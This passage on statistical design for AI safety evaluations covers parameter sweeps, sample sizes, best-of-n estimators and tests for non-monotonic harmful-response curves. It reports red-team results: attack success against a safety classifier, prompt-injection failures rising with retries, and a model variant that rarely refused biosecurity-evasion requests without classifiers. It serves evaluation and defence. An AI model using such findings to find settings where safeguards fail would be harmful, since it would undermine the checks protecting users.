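Evaluators also use a common setting to make models comparable, but one isn't always available. GPT-5.2 doesn't let users set a temperature, so Gringras repeated the main analysis without that model. The effect of map-reduce barely changed, from −7.3 to −7.4 points. A common setting makes the test conditions equal, but it doesn't make the comparison representative, because one model may be near its peak at that setting while another is far from its own. The steering directions that Joad and colleagues studied differed in this way when they shared one strength.

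A test at a single operating point is most convincing when the developer controls the setting and users can't change it. For example, Fable 5.1 always thinks, so its harmful-response rate without thinking is irrelevant to users. The system prompt, however, can vary. Anthropic found that 99.53% of the model's responses to harmful requests were harmless on its own chat site, which adds safety instructions. Developers who use the model through its API can leave those instructions out, and the rate was then 94.67%, so the share of responses that failed the test was about 11 times as high. Reporting both figures, as Anthropic does, describes the two cases better than reporting only one figure or the average.

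Neither figure exactly measures the deployed system, because Anthropic ran these tests without the extra safeguards it uses in production. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 also reports tests of coding and computer-use agents without these safeguards. Including safeguards can make it harder to tell what a score measures. In the adaptive coding test, a safety classifier diverted 95% of the requests meant for Fable 5.1 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the reported attack success rate of 9.26% is realistic for that setup but is weak evidence about Fable 5.1 itself.

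The operating-point defense is weakest for models with downloadable weights, because their users control every setting. It is also incomplete for commercial models, because an attacker who fails once can try again. On the known prompt-injection attacks, Fable 5.1's failure rate rose from 0.1% after one attempt to 1.0% after 15.

Testing configurations other than the one used in production can also expose a weakness that another safeguard hides. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of an OpenAI model with several safeguard configurations. Every variant with full production safeguards refused every request in a set seeking help to evade biosecurity screening. With the external classifiers switched off, an early variant rarely refused. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request even without the classifiers. Tests of the production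 configuration alone would have missed the early variant's weakness, which could have mattered whenever the classifiers failed to catch a harmful request.

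## How many settings and samples a sweep needs

An evaluator can use simple calculations to choose how closely to space the settings in a sweep and how many responses to collect at each one. The evaluator must first decide how narrow a hazard the sweep has to catch and how large a change in the harmful-response rate would matter.

### Spacing and the width of a hazard

Suppose the rate is unacceptable over a stretch of the control variable with width w. An evenly spaced grid always has a setting inside that stretch if its spacing h is less than w. If h is greater than w, a randomly positioned grid has a setting inside it with probability w/h.

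For a single variable, choosing each setting at random works less well than using an even grid. If the hazard covers a fraction q of the range, K random settings all miss it with probability (1 − q)^K, by a formula in *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024). Five random settings miss a hazard covering 10% of the range 59% of the time, and reducing that chance below 5% takes 29 settings. An even grid of 12 settings that includes both ends of the range can't miss it.

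The width of the region a sweep must hit depends on what counts as finding the hazard. In the earlier example of compliance and coherence, the harmful-response rate is above half its peak in a region about 1.22 units wide, so a sweep of four evenly spaced settings from 0 to 3 is sure to have at least one inside it. The region above 90% of the peak is only 0.49 units wide, so the sweep needs eight settings to be sure of hitting it.

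### Linear or logarithmic spacing

A grid's settings can be spaced by equal differences (1, 2, 3, 4) or equal ratios (1, 10, 100, 1,000). Equal-ratio spacing, also called logarithmic, suits variables such as the number of samples or the learning rate, where going from 1 to 10 matters about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. If an evaluator draws learning rates uniformly between 0.00001 and 0.1, 90% of them will be above 0.01.

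The earlier example of a best-of-n system behind a safety filter shows the difference. Its probability of an unsafe response peaks at 81% with 156 candidates. Both grids below have four settings.

| Spacing | Candidates N | Probability of an unsafe response |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1; 1,667; 3,334; 5,000 | 1.9%; 19%; 3.6%; 0.7% |
| Logarithmic | 1; 17; 292; 5,000 | 1.9%; 27%; 74%; 0.7% |

A logarithmic grid never reaches zero, so the evaluator has to add the zero setting separately for variables like steering strength or the share of bad training data.

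### Several variables at once

The number of combinations in a full grid is the product of the number of values for each variable. Five temperatures, five context lengths and five effort levels make 125 combinations. *Hyperparameter Optimization* (2021) points out that refining the grid also takes a lot of computation. Adding a midpoint between neighboring values increases the grid from four settings to seven with one variable, but from 64 to 343 with three.

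In *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, Bergstra and Bengio (2012) argued for testing random combinations instead of a grid because usually only a few variables matter. If only one of two variables affects the result, a grid of nine trials tests three values of that variable, while nine random trials test nine. The gap widens with more variables. With 60 runs and six variables, a grid tests about two values per variable and random search tests 60, according to *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026).

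That argument is weaker for hazards that need a particular combination of settings. Suppose a hazard appears only when each of three variables is in a dangerous interval covering 10% of its range. The hazard fills 0.1% of the space, so random search needs 2,995 trials for a 95% chance of sampling a point in it. A full grid with 12 values per variable is certain to include such a point and takes 1,728 trials. But if only one of the variables matters, 29 random trials give the same chance.

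Random trials can also cluster. Four random points in a square land in four different quarters only 9% of the time. For eight points in a cube, the chance of reaching all eight sub-cubes is 0.24%. (*Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* mistakenly gives 9% for the cube.) Latin hypercube sampling reduces the problem by dividing each variable's range into n intervals and placing exactly one of the n trials in each. The evidence that such methods help is mixed. *Hyperparameter Optimization* finds no significant advantage over plain random search, but *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* cites experiments in which related methods consistently did better on deep learning tasks.

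### What a slope limit guarantees

Spacing alone puts no ceiling on a peak that is narrower than the gaps. A limit on how steeply the curve can change does. Let two neighboring settings a distance h apart have rates a and b, and suppose the rate can't change by more than L per unit. At a distance t from the first setting, the rate is at most a + Lt, and also at most b + L(h − t). The two lines cross at the highest value the curve could reach, which is

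(a + b + Lh)/2.

Zhang (2019) works through the same construction for a minimum in *Derivative-Free Global Optimization Algorithms*. If two settings one unit apart both give a rate of 2%, and the rate can change by at most 40 percentage points per unit, it could peak as high as 22% between them. To guarantee that the rate stays under 5%, the evaluator would need settings no more than 0.15 units apart.

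The readings are also uncertain. If each 2% came from two harmful responses in 100, the true rates could plausibly be as high as 6%, which raises the ceiling to about 26%.

Ruling out a bump takes this effort even when all the readings are identical. Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates*, note that any single evaluation finds the maximum of a constant function, but proving that it has no bump higher than ε takes roughly (L/ε)^d evaluations with d variables. They give the example of nuclear engineering, where regulators may require proof of the worst case and not just a good search for it.

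L is hard to justify, but for best-of-n sampling a limit can be derived. Let r(u) be the share of responses at proxy rank u that are harmful. Substituting v = −n log u into the earlier formula for the derivative of f shows that the slope of the harmful-response rate against log n is the average of r × (1 − v), where v follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. Since r lies between 0 and 1, this average can't exceed 1/e in size, whatever the reward model. The rate therefore changes by at most 37 percentage points per unit of log n, or about 40 points each time n triples. If a sweep over n = 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on found a rate of 2% at every setting, the rate between neighboring settings could not exceed roughly 22%, apart from sampling error.

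Steering has a much weaker guarantee. In the simplified model that Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyze, each unit of steering strength changes the total probability of any group of next words by at most a quarter of the gap between the highest and lowest M. In the earlier example with "cannot" and "sorry", that limit is about 104 percentage points. For a full response, the limit grows in proportion to the number of words, so it soon becomes useless.

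Without a theoretical limit on the slope, an evaluator might add a margin to the steepest slope in a pilot, but a coarse pilot understates slopes. In the compliance and coherence example, readings at 0 and 3 give a slope of zero, although the true curve climbs by up to 95 points per unit. Readings can disprove a proposed limit L if two adjacent ones differ by more than Lh, but they can't confirm it. Zhang observes that a safe value of L tends to be very large, which makes the ceiling uninformative.

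The method fails when behavior changes abruptly at a threshold. Suppose an agent loses its safety instructions when its context passes one length and loses the ability to finish tasks at a greater length. The harmful-response rate jumps at the first length and drops at the second, so no finite L applies, and low rates measured on either side don't limit how high the rate can be in between. A sweep is sure to find the hazard only if its settings are closer together than the two thresholds.

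### Samples per setting

Entering a hazard is no use if the reading there is too noisy to stand out. To distinguish true rates p₁ and p₂ in a two-sided test at the 5% level, with an 80% chance of success (the test's power), the number of independent responses needed at each setting is approximately

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p̄ is the average of the two rates. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, automates this kind of calculation.

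| Rates to distinguish | Independent responses per setting |
|---|---|
| 20% and 50% | 39 |
| 2% and 22% | 41 |
| 20% and 30% | 294 |
| 2% and 5% | 588 |
| 20% and 25% | 1,094 |

To show a reversal, a sweep must detect both a rise and a fall. If the true rates at three settings are 20%, 30% and 20%, then 294 responses per setting give an 80% chance of detecting each change but only about a 70% chance of detecting both.

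Testing many pairs of settings also makes a false positive more likely. Five settings make ten pairs, so the simplest correction divides the 5% significance level by ten. To detect a difference between rates of 20% and 30%, each setting then needs 498 samples instead of 294. *evalci* offers two less strict corrections, Holm's and Benjamini–Hochberg, and applies them to every comparison so that users can't correct only for the ones they choose to report.

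### Why repeated responses count for less

These numbers assume independent responses, and ten responses to one prompt aren't independent evidence about prompts in general. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates two sources of variance. With n prompts and K responses to each, the variance of the average score is

(variance between prompts + average variance within a prompt / K) / n.

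Sampling more responses per prompt (a larger K) reduces only the second part of the variance. In Miller's example, the prompts' true rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and even unlimited responses per prompt would remove only two-thirds of the variance. Under that assumption, 300 responses, ten for each of 30 prompts, give an estimate as precise as one from 75 responses to 75 different prompts.

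Related prompts cause the same problem. On one reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the usual one, equivalent to having a ninth of the data. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40–60% too small. Its remedy is to resample whole questions with all their paraphrases when estimating uncertainty.

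Repetition is more useful when every setting uses the same prompts, because the evaluator can compare each prompt's results across settings, which partly cancels differences in difficulty between prompts. For 198 prompts with true rates spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a correlation of 0.5 between two settings, going from one response per prompt to ten lowers the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 12.9 percentage points to 6.8. (Miller reports 13.2 and 7.5 because of an arithmetic error in the variance.) Neighboring settings of one model probably correlate more strongly, which would make repetition even more useful.

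The benefit of taking more responses per prompt also changes along a temperature sweep. At temperature 0, a prompt gives nearly the same result every time, so more responses add little, and only more prompts improve the estimate of the average. Broadwater instead took the most responses per prompt at temperature 0, which helps find prompts that fail only occasionally. For most prompts, Broadwater's estimates settled only after about 20 to 50 responses, and 82% of prompt-model combinations showed no failure in the first, three-response test.

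### Reversals that vanish with more data

Small samples often produce reversals. If the true rate is the same at every setting, every order of the readings is equally likely, and the probability that k readings rise throughout or fall throughout is 2/k!. For five settings that is 1.7%, so a flat curve will appear to change direction 98% of the time. With eleven settings, a flat curve will appear to change direction six times on average.

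In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, Fukui (2026) simulated groups of ten agents under escalating social pressure and varied the share of agents with a safety instruction in their system prompt. The main outcome was an index based on keyword counts, which rose with sexual content and private thoughts and fell with protective language. A Japanese-language pilot tested 11 shares with two runs each and suggested both a non-monotonic curve and a threshold.

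The next experiment used five shares, with 15 runs per share in Japanese and 15 in English. The average index rose at every step in Japanese and fell at every step in English, and tests found no significant curvature in either language. Runs varied so much that the pilot could establish little. If the true curve in Japanese is a straight line, the index rises by about 0.15 for each additional agent with the instruction. An average of two runs has a standard error of roughly 1.3, so nearly half the steps in such a pilot would go down by chance.

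Fukui then collected 1,174 runs in 16 languages. A line with a kink at 50% fitted no better than a straight one by the criterion set in advance, so the data didn't support the threshold. Some curves could still be non-monotonic, because Fukui tried only one position for the kink and reported a single comparison per outcome for all the languages together, although the index moved in different directions in different languages. In the two-language experiment, each average had a standard error of about 0.5, so a modest bump could have gone undetected.

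### More settings or more samples

When the total number of responses is fixed, each added setting leaves fewer for the others. Suppose an evaluator can collect 600 independent responses. The harmful-response rate is 20% across one-tenth of the range and 2% everywhere else, but the evaluator doesn't know where that tenth is. The evaluator flags a setting if it produces too many harmful responses to be consistent with a 2% rate, using a cutoff that keeps the chance of any false alarm in the sweep below 5%.

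| Settings | Responses at each | Cutoff for flagging | Chance of finding the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 200 | 10 | 30% |
| 5 | 120 | 8 | 50% |
| 10 | 60 | 6 | 99% |
| 20 | 30 | 5 | 93% |
| 60 | 10 | 4 | 54% |

A sweep with three or five settings usually fails because none of them falls inside the hazardous range, and more responses at those settings can't help. With 60 settings, six fall inside the range, but ten responses per setting are seldom enough to flag any of them. The best number of settings is therefore close to the smallest number that guarantees at least one falls inside the range.

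Spreading responses over more settings makes the estimate at each one less precise, though pooling neighboring settings can recover part of that loss. Six neighboring settings with ten responses each contain as much data about the hazard as one setting with 60. But no analysis can recover the rate in a region the sweep skipped. When the evaluator is unsure how wide a hazard might be, this favors more settings over more responses per setting, or a small first sweep to decide where to add more.

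The balance between settings and samples shifts for mild hazards, which need more samples per setting. If the rate rose only from 2% to 5%, distinguishing a setting inside the hazard from one outside it would take 588 responses at each, about twice the whole budget. The balance also shifts in training experiments, where each added setting means training at least one more model. There the random seed replaces the prompt in Miller's formula, so collecting more answers from one trained model can't make up for having too few models.

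## Sampling designs and tests that find reversals

Some sweeps need far fewer responses than they seem to. In best-of-n sampling, for example, one pool of N responses to a prompt is enough to compute the results for every n up to N.

### Every n from one pool

Sort the N responses from lowest to highest proxy reward. Best-of-n on this pool means picking n of them at random and returning the highest-ranked one. There are C(N, n) equally likely picks, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. As *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) explains, the response of rank i wins exactly when the pick includes it and takes the other n − 1 from the i − 1 responses below it. The probability of returning it is therefore

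C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n).

The estimated harmful-response rate at n is the sum of these probabilities over the harmful responses. The table gives this estimate for a pool of four responses in which only the second-best by proxy reward is harmful.

| Rank by proxy reward | Harmful | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | No | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | No | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
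| 3 | Yes | 1/4 | 2/6 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 4 (highest) | No | 1/4 | 3/6 | 3/4 | 1 |
| Estimated harmful-response rate | | 25% | 33% | 25% | 0% |

Four responses are enough to show a rise and a fall, though an evaluator would average over many prompts before trusting the result. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that the estimate is unbiased when the measured score is also used to rank the responses, and the same argument works for a separate harm label. Separate tests at n = 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256 take 511 responses per prompt, while a single pool of 256 covers every n from 1 to 256. Gao and colleagues used this kind of estimator for every n below their maximum. The estimator also works with a safety filter if the evaluator ranks rejected responses last and labels them "no answer".

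The method assumes that the responses are independent draws under one fixed configuration, and it gets less precise as n approaches N. The top-ranked response has weight n/N, so at n = N the estimate for each prompt depends on a single response. With N = 256, the pool is equivalent to about 30 equally weighted responses at n = 16 but only about three at n = 128. Neighboring estimates also share most of their data, so a few unusual responses can produce a smooth bump that looks real. Resampling whole prompts gives a valid margin of error.

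The harm label must not come from the same noisy score that picked the winner. *Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) studies a judge that scores every candidate K times. If selection uses all K scores, no single estimator built from those scores is unbiased in every case. Holding back one score per candidate from selection, or scoring the winner once more, solves the problem.

### Reweighting responses across temperatures

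Temperature seems to offer a similar saving. The token scores that gave a response its probability at temperature T₀ also determine its probability at another temperature T. An evaluator can therefore sample at T₀, give each response the weight

w = (probability at T) / (probability at T₀),

and average w over all responses, counting harmless ones as zero. This is importance sampling, and it gives an unbiased estimate of the harmful-response rate at T as long as every response possible at T is also possible at T₀. Samples from temperature 0 fail that condition. The evaluator also needs the model's scores for the whole vocabulary, which many commercial interfaces don't provide.

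The larger problem is variance. A response's weight is the product of one factor per token, so small differences compound. Suppose every token is a choice between two options with probabilities of 90% and 10% at temperature 1. At temperature 1.2, the probabilities become 86.2% and 13.8%. The average squared factor is 1.016 per token, so the average squared weight of an L-token response is 1.016^L, and the effective number of responses is divided by that amount.

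| Tokens per response | Effective number out of 1,000 responses |
|---|---|
| 1 | 984 |
| 10 | 852 |
| 100 | 202 |
| 300 | 8 |

A useful harmful answer often has hundreds of tokens, so reweighting is practical only for very small changes in temperature or for outcomes that the first few tokens determine, such as whether a reply opens with a refusal. In other cases, it is better to sample again at the new temperature.

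### A wide pass, then a closer look

Testing most control variables requires generating new responses at every setting, so the choice of settings matters more. A two-stage sweep starts with a wide, coarse pass and uses the results to choose the remaining settings.

The first pass should continue until the behavior visibly collapses, because stopping earlier leaves open whether the rate would have climbed further. A steering sweep should run until the output is mostly gibberish, and a context-length sweep until the agent fails its harmless tasks too or the context reaches the model's limit.

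Best-of-n has no such collapse, so there the sweep should run at least as far as the largest n that anyone might deploy.

The second stage adds settings around peaks and inside steep steps. The tempting shortcut is to refine only around the highest reading. Consider an invented harmful-response rate with a broad peak at strength 1 and a narrow one at 2.25:

0.02 + 0.40 exp(−((x − 1)/0.4)²) + 0.70 exp(−((x − 2.25)/0.15)²).

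| Strength x | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | 2% | 10% | 42% | 10% | 6% | 6% | 2% |

Refining around strength 1 would confirm a maximum of 42%, but the true maximum is 72%, at strength 2.25. The only hint in the first pass is two readings of 6%, slightly above the 2% at either end. Testing one setting between them would reveal the second peak. It makes sense to reserve part of the second stage for gaps like this one, where the settings on both sides look fairly safe.

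### Interval search

If a curve has only one peak, an evaluator can find it with few settings. Golden-section search tests two settings, 38.2% and 61.8% of the way along the range. If the rate is higher at the first, the peak can't lie beyond the second, so the evaluator discards that part of the range and repeats the search on the rest. These proportions let the evaluator reuse one earlier result in each round, so every round after the first needs only one new setting. Nine settings narrow a range of 3 units to 0.064, while an even grid would need about 95 to do the same.

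On the curve with two peaks, the search fails at the first step. It tests strengths 1.15 and 1.85, finds rates of 37% and 2.5%, and discards everything above 1.85, including the 72% peak. The one-turning-point theorem of Khalaf and colleagues would justify this search for best-of-n, but the theorem doesn't hold in general.

Noise is also a problem, because one wrong comparison can permanently discard the peak. Near the peak the two rates are almost equal, and telling 77% from 75% takes about 7,000 responses at each setting. Mistakes there do little harm if the evaluator only wants the peak's height, but they matter if the evaluator needs its exact position.

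### Choosing settings from a fitted curve

Active learning fits a curve to the readings so far and uses the fit to decide where to measure next. The usual choice is a Gaussian process, which treats the unknown curve as a random smooth function and gives an average and a margin of error at every setting. The evaluator then measures where the margin is widest. If the evaluator assumes the curve is smoother than it really is, the margin will be narrow across a gap that hides a sharp bump.

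Gaussian processes can also produce false reversals. Navabi and Takoudis (2026), in *Shape-Constrained Bayesian Active Learning of Self-Limiting Saturation Curves*, tested them on simulated chemical responses that only rise and level off. In most fits, the average curve turned downward somewhere, and 12–46% of the actively chosen measurements fell where the fit was wrongly declining. A dip in the fitted curve is therefore a reason to take measurements there but isn't itself evidence of a reversal.

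Their remedy is to build the curve from steps that only rise, each with a positive weight, so every possible fit is monotone. This suits their chemistry, but it would be a bad choice for a safety sweep because no data could make the curve fall. A model restricted to one peak would likewise hide a second peak.

The method also can't show whether the curve has leveled off by the end of the tested range. It reports the probability that the response at a given setting is still below its plateau, and takes the plateau to be the value at the largest setting tested. That probability is zero at the largest setting by construction, even if the true curve is still climbing there. Navabi and Takoudis therefore also measure the share of the final value that the curve gains over the last doubling of the input. A large share means that the range was too short.

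For the earlier curve of compliance times coherence, the check works if the sweep stops at strength 1. The rate rises from 11.9% at 0.5 to 49.1% at 1, so the last doubling accounts for 76% of the final value. But if the sweep stops at 2, the check gives zero, because the rate is 49.1% at both 1 and 2. The curve appears to have leveled off, although it rose to 78% and fell again between those two strengths.

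Even where the method's assumptions held, active selection of settings clearly beat random selection but only slightly beat a logarithmic grid of the same size. It also measured some settings repeatedly, so a design with 20 measurements had about 13 distinct settings on average, with nearly five of the measurements at the upper end of the range.

### Why a quadratic term proves little

After collecting the measurements, the evaluator has to decide whether an apparent reversal is real. A common approach is to fit y = a + bx + cx² and check whether c differs significantly from zero. However, this only tests for curvature, which a monotonic relationship can also have.

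Suppose the true harmful-response rate at setting x is 60% × (1 − e^(−x)), which rises quickly and levels off. At settings 0 to 6, the rates are 0%, 37.9%, 51.9%, 57.0%, 58.9%, 59.6% and 59.9%. The best-fitting quadratic peaks at 64% near x = 4.3 and falls to 56% at x = 6. With enough responses, the coefficient c on x² will be highly significant, even though the true rate never falls.

*Bending Over Backwards* (Simonsohn, 2025) traces a published example to the same cause. A survey of 188 workers and their supervisors had reported that creativity peaks at moderate use of AI. But 38% of the workers were at the bottom of the seven-point scale for AI use, and fewer than 10% were at the top. The quadratic bent downward at the top to fit a steep rise at the bottom. When Simonsohn removed the lowest scores, the downturn disappeared, even though the data at the top hadn't changed.

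*With or Without U?* proposes a corrected quadratic test, but Simonsohn objects that the test is valid only if the true curve is quadratic, which an evaluator cannot confirm.

### Two lines instead of one curve

*Two-lines* (Simonsohn, 2017; journal version 2018) proposed a different test, which splits the settings into a low group and a high group and fits a separate straight line to each. The test establishes a reversal only if the two slopes have opposite signs and both are significant. The lines don't have to meet, because each one only estimates the average slope in its own part of the range. The "Robin Hood" procedure chooses the split to strengthen the weaker line, even though this weakens the stronger one. On the AI creativity data, the test gives p = 0.81.

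Yair Heller, a reader, found that the first version of the test gave about 20% false positives in a case where the noise was greater in one part of the range than in the other. Simonsohn fixed this by using robust standard errors, which don't assume equal noise. Safety sweeps need this correction because the variance of a single response is about 13 times as high at a rate of 50% as at 2%. Andrew Gelman, the statistician who passed on Heller's example, wrote in *Post publication review succeeds* (2017) that he doesn't accept the framework of hypothesis tests and false-positive rates that both sides' arguments rely on.

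The two-lines test checks for one overall reversal and can miss a local one. Suppose the rates across a sweep are 10%, 20%, 45%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%. No split produces a line that slopes significantly downward over three or more settings, so the test misses the drop from 45% to 30%.

Kostyshak (2017), in *Non-Parametric Testing of U-Shaped Relationships*, offers an alternative based on critical bandwidth, the amount of smoothing needed before the fitted curve has the hypothesized shape. If the curve needs a lot of smoothing, that shape is probably wrong. According to *Flatness-Robust Critical Bandwidth* (2025), such tests can fail if the true curve is flat over even a small interval. This is a serious limitation for safety curves, which are often flat near 0% or 100%. The paper proposes excluding the flat parts.

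### Testing for any departure from monotonicity

Other tests assume that the curve is monotonic and look for evidence against that assumption. Isotonic regression finds the non-decreasing curve closest to the data. Its standard algorithm goes through the readings in order and, whenever a reading is lower than the previous one, replaces both with their average, merging further back if necessary. For the seven rates in the compliance and coherence example (2%, 12%, 49%, 78%, 49%, 12%, 2%), the result is 2%, 12% and then 38% five times.

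The distance between the readings and the isotonic fit can serve as a test statistic. The evaluator simulates many sweeps in which the true curve is monotonic and checks how often chance produces a distance at least as large. Publishing only the isotonic curve would hide the reversal.

The simulation must start from a monotonic curve, and the cautious choice is a flat one, where chance reversals are most common. *Testing Regression Monotonicity in Econometric Models* (Chetverikov, 2012) shows that this choice reduces power when parts of the true curve clearly rise. Chetverikov's test compares pairs of observations and gives weight to those in which the higher setting has the lower outcome. It repeats this for many regions and scales and takes the strongest result. The significance threshold is calculated without the parts of the curve that are clearly rising.

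An evaluator usually also wants to know where the curve turns. Akakpo, Balabdaoui and Durot (2014), in *Testing monotonicity via local least concave majorants*, test every interval of the range and identify those where the curve is not monotonic, while keeping the overall false-positive rate at the chosen level. If a curve never rises, its running total is concave (it bends only downward). The test measures how far the observed total dips below the lowest concave curve that covers it. For a curve that should never fall, the evaluator flips the sign.

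Their theory implies that how detectable a bump is depends roughly on its height times the square root of its width, so a bump a quarter as wide has to be twice as high to be equally detectable. This assumes that the measurements are spread evenly over the whole range. If a sweep has only seven settings and the bump lies between two of them, none of these tests can detect it, so a non-significant result is not evidence that the curve is monotonic.

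### Guarantees that allow a narrow bump

In computer science, property testing is the study of how few measurements it takes to check a property like monotonicity. *Testing k-Monotonicity* (Canonne, Grigorescu and colleagues, 2016) studies functions that take only the values 0 and 1. If 0 stands for a safe setting and 1 for a dangerous one, the k = 2 case allows one dangerous interval with safe settings on both sides, but not two such intervals.

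On a line, the number of measurements these tests need is proportional to k/ε and doesn't depend on how many settings exist, so it can be very small. But the tests only have to reject functions that are far from the property, meaning that at least a fraction ε of all values would have to change before the property held. Suppose a sweep has 1,000 possible settings and the only dangerous ones are ten in the middle. Changing those ten values, 1% of the total, would make the function constant and therefore monotonic. A monotonicity test with ε = 5% may therefore accept the original function without breaking its guarantee.

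That is reasonable if errors matter in proportion to their number, but wrong for safety if the system's operating point is one of the ten. An evaluator can set ε below the width of the narrowest hazard that matters, but the number of measurements then grows in proportion to 1/ε, as it does for an even grid. The basic theory also assumes that each measurement is correct, whereas a real sweep needs many responses to decide whether one setting is dangerous.

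### A precedent in toxicology

Toxicologists have argued about the same problem for years. A standard animal study compares about three doses of a chemical with an untreated control group, and regulators use the results to set limits for much lower human exposure. In *A Clash of Old and New Scientific Concepts in Toxicity*, Myers, Zoeller and vom Saal (2009) challenged the assumption that high doses of hormone-like chemicals predict the effects of low doses.

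In their 2012 review, *Hormones and endocrine-disrupting chemicals*, Vandenberg and colleagues used hundreds of examples from cells, animals and human populations to argue that non-monotonic responses are "remarkably common" for hormones and chemicals that interfere with them. They concluded that safety testing needed fundamental changes. Rhomberg and Goodman replied the same year in *Low-dose effects and nonmonotonic dose–responses of endocrine disrupting chemicals* that the review cited studies selectively, presented them as anecdotes and treated any statistically significant association as proof of harm.

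The European Food Safety Authority's *Opinion on the impact of non-monotonic dose responses* (More, Benford and colleagues, 2021) assessed how much of the evidence for reversals holds up. It built on an earlier review of studies with at least five dose groups in which signs of a reversal had been reported. The reviewers applied six checks to 179 sets of animal data, including whether chance or a single outlying dose group could explain the pattern and whether the effect in either direction was smaller than 5%. Only 10 data sets passed all six checks, and another 36 passed five. In most of the rest, a single outlying dose group probably caused the apparent reversal.

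Those figures support the critics' complaint about weak examples, but they don't show that real reversals are rare. With five doses, a real but narrow peak will often appear in only one group, just as an outlier would. Three studies of caffeine and movement in rodents failed that check, yet More and colleagues considered the reversals plausible because caffeine stimulates movement at low doses and suppresses it at high ones through a different mechanism. Repeating the odd dose along with its close neighbors would distinguish a real peak from an outlier, and this is much easier to do with a language model than with animals.

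More and colleagues concluded that the existing approach to risk assessment remains valid, partly because regulators set limits from the lowest doses that cause harm, so a reversal at high doses doesn't change the limit. Reversals at low doses can matter, and the authority recommended testing more low doses when one is suspected. It also acknowledged that standard studies have too few doses to identify reversals well. It found a plausible reversal in testosterone levels after birth for the plasticizer DEHP, but no clear indication of a reversal for bisphenol A.

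The Food Packaging Forum, a nonprofit that follows research on chemicals in packaging, called the draft opinion "not useful in its present state" and wanted experts with more relevant knowledge to redo it. It said the Endocrine Society agreed. But both sides support better designs. According to the Forum's *Regulatory relevance of nonmonotonic responses*, Hill and colleagues asked in 2018 for more doses, wider ranges and agreed statistical methods, and the authority's own recommendations are similar.

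### A protocol with 3,000 responses

For example, an evaluator could combine these designs to study the curve of compliance times coherence, without knowing its shape, by collecting up to 3,000 responses. At 500 tokens each, those responses would total 1.5 million output tokens. Gringras collected more than 20 times as many responses for the main study of scaffolds.

The first stage uses 200 prompts, each answered once at every setting. Strength starts at 0 and goes up in steps of 0.6. The judge records separately whether each response complies and whether it is coherent. The evaluator decides in advance to stop when fewer than 5% of responses are coherent at two settings in a row. That happens at 3.0 and 3.6, after seven settings and 1,400 responses.

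The rate is highest at strengths 1.2 and 1.8, at 66% for both, which suggests a peak between them. It changes fastest from 0.6 to 1.2 and from 1.8 to 2.4. The second stage therefore adds strengths 1.5, 0.9 and 2.1. It also adds 0.3, because a developer who wants only mild steering might deploy there. At each new strength, the evaluator collects 400 responses to 400 prompts that the first stage didn't use, or 1,600 responses in total. The table gives the rates that the evaluator would measure on average.

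| Strength | Stage | Responses | Coherent | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | First | 200 | 100% | 1.8% |
| 0.3 | Second | 400 | 99.9% | 5.7% |
| 0.6 | First | 200 | 99.6% | 16.7% |
| 0.9 | Second | 400 | 98.8% | 39.6% |
| 1.2 | First | 200 | 96.1% | 66.3% |
| 1.5 | Second | 400 | 88.1% | 77.6% |
| 1.8 | First | 200 | 69.0% | 66.3% |
| 2.1 | Second | 400 | 40.1% | 39.6% |
| 2.4 | First | 200 | 16.8% | 16.7% |
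| 3.0 | First | 200 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 3.6 | First | 200 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Before the second stage begins, the evaluator records that the rate at 1.5 will be the headline figure. The 400 new responses at that setting played no part in choosing it, and they give an estimate of 77.6%, plus or minus about four points. If another new setting had a higher rate, the evaluator would need more responses there before reporting that rate as the maximum. Simply reporting the highest of the eleven measured rates would bring back the upward bias.

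The test for a reversal, also fixed in advance, requires the rate at 1.5 to be significantly higher than the rates at both 0.9 and 2.1. Each difference is 38 points, about 12 standard errors, so the second stage alone establishes the rise and the fall.

An even grid of eleven settings, with about 273 responses each, would have done nearly as well on this curve because it would include strength 1.44, where the rate is 77.1%. The two-stage design gives a slightly smaller margin of error and an estimate free of selection bias. Its advantage would be larger if the peak were narrower or the first guess at the range were far off. It can still miss a hazardous range less than 0.3 wide below strength 2.4, or less than 0.6 wide above it.

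The evaluator then publishes all eleven rows, each with its counts of refusals, incoherent replies and harmful replies, along with the prompts, the judge's instructions and the stopping rule. A developer planning to steer at 0.3 can look up the result for that strength, 5.7%, and anyone who suspects a narrow peak between 2.4 and 3.0 can see that the evaluator tested no strengths in that gap.
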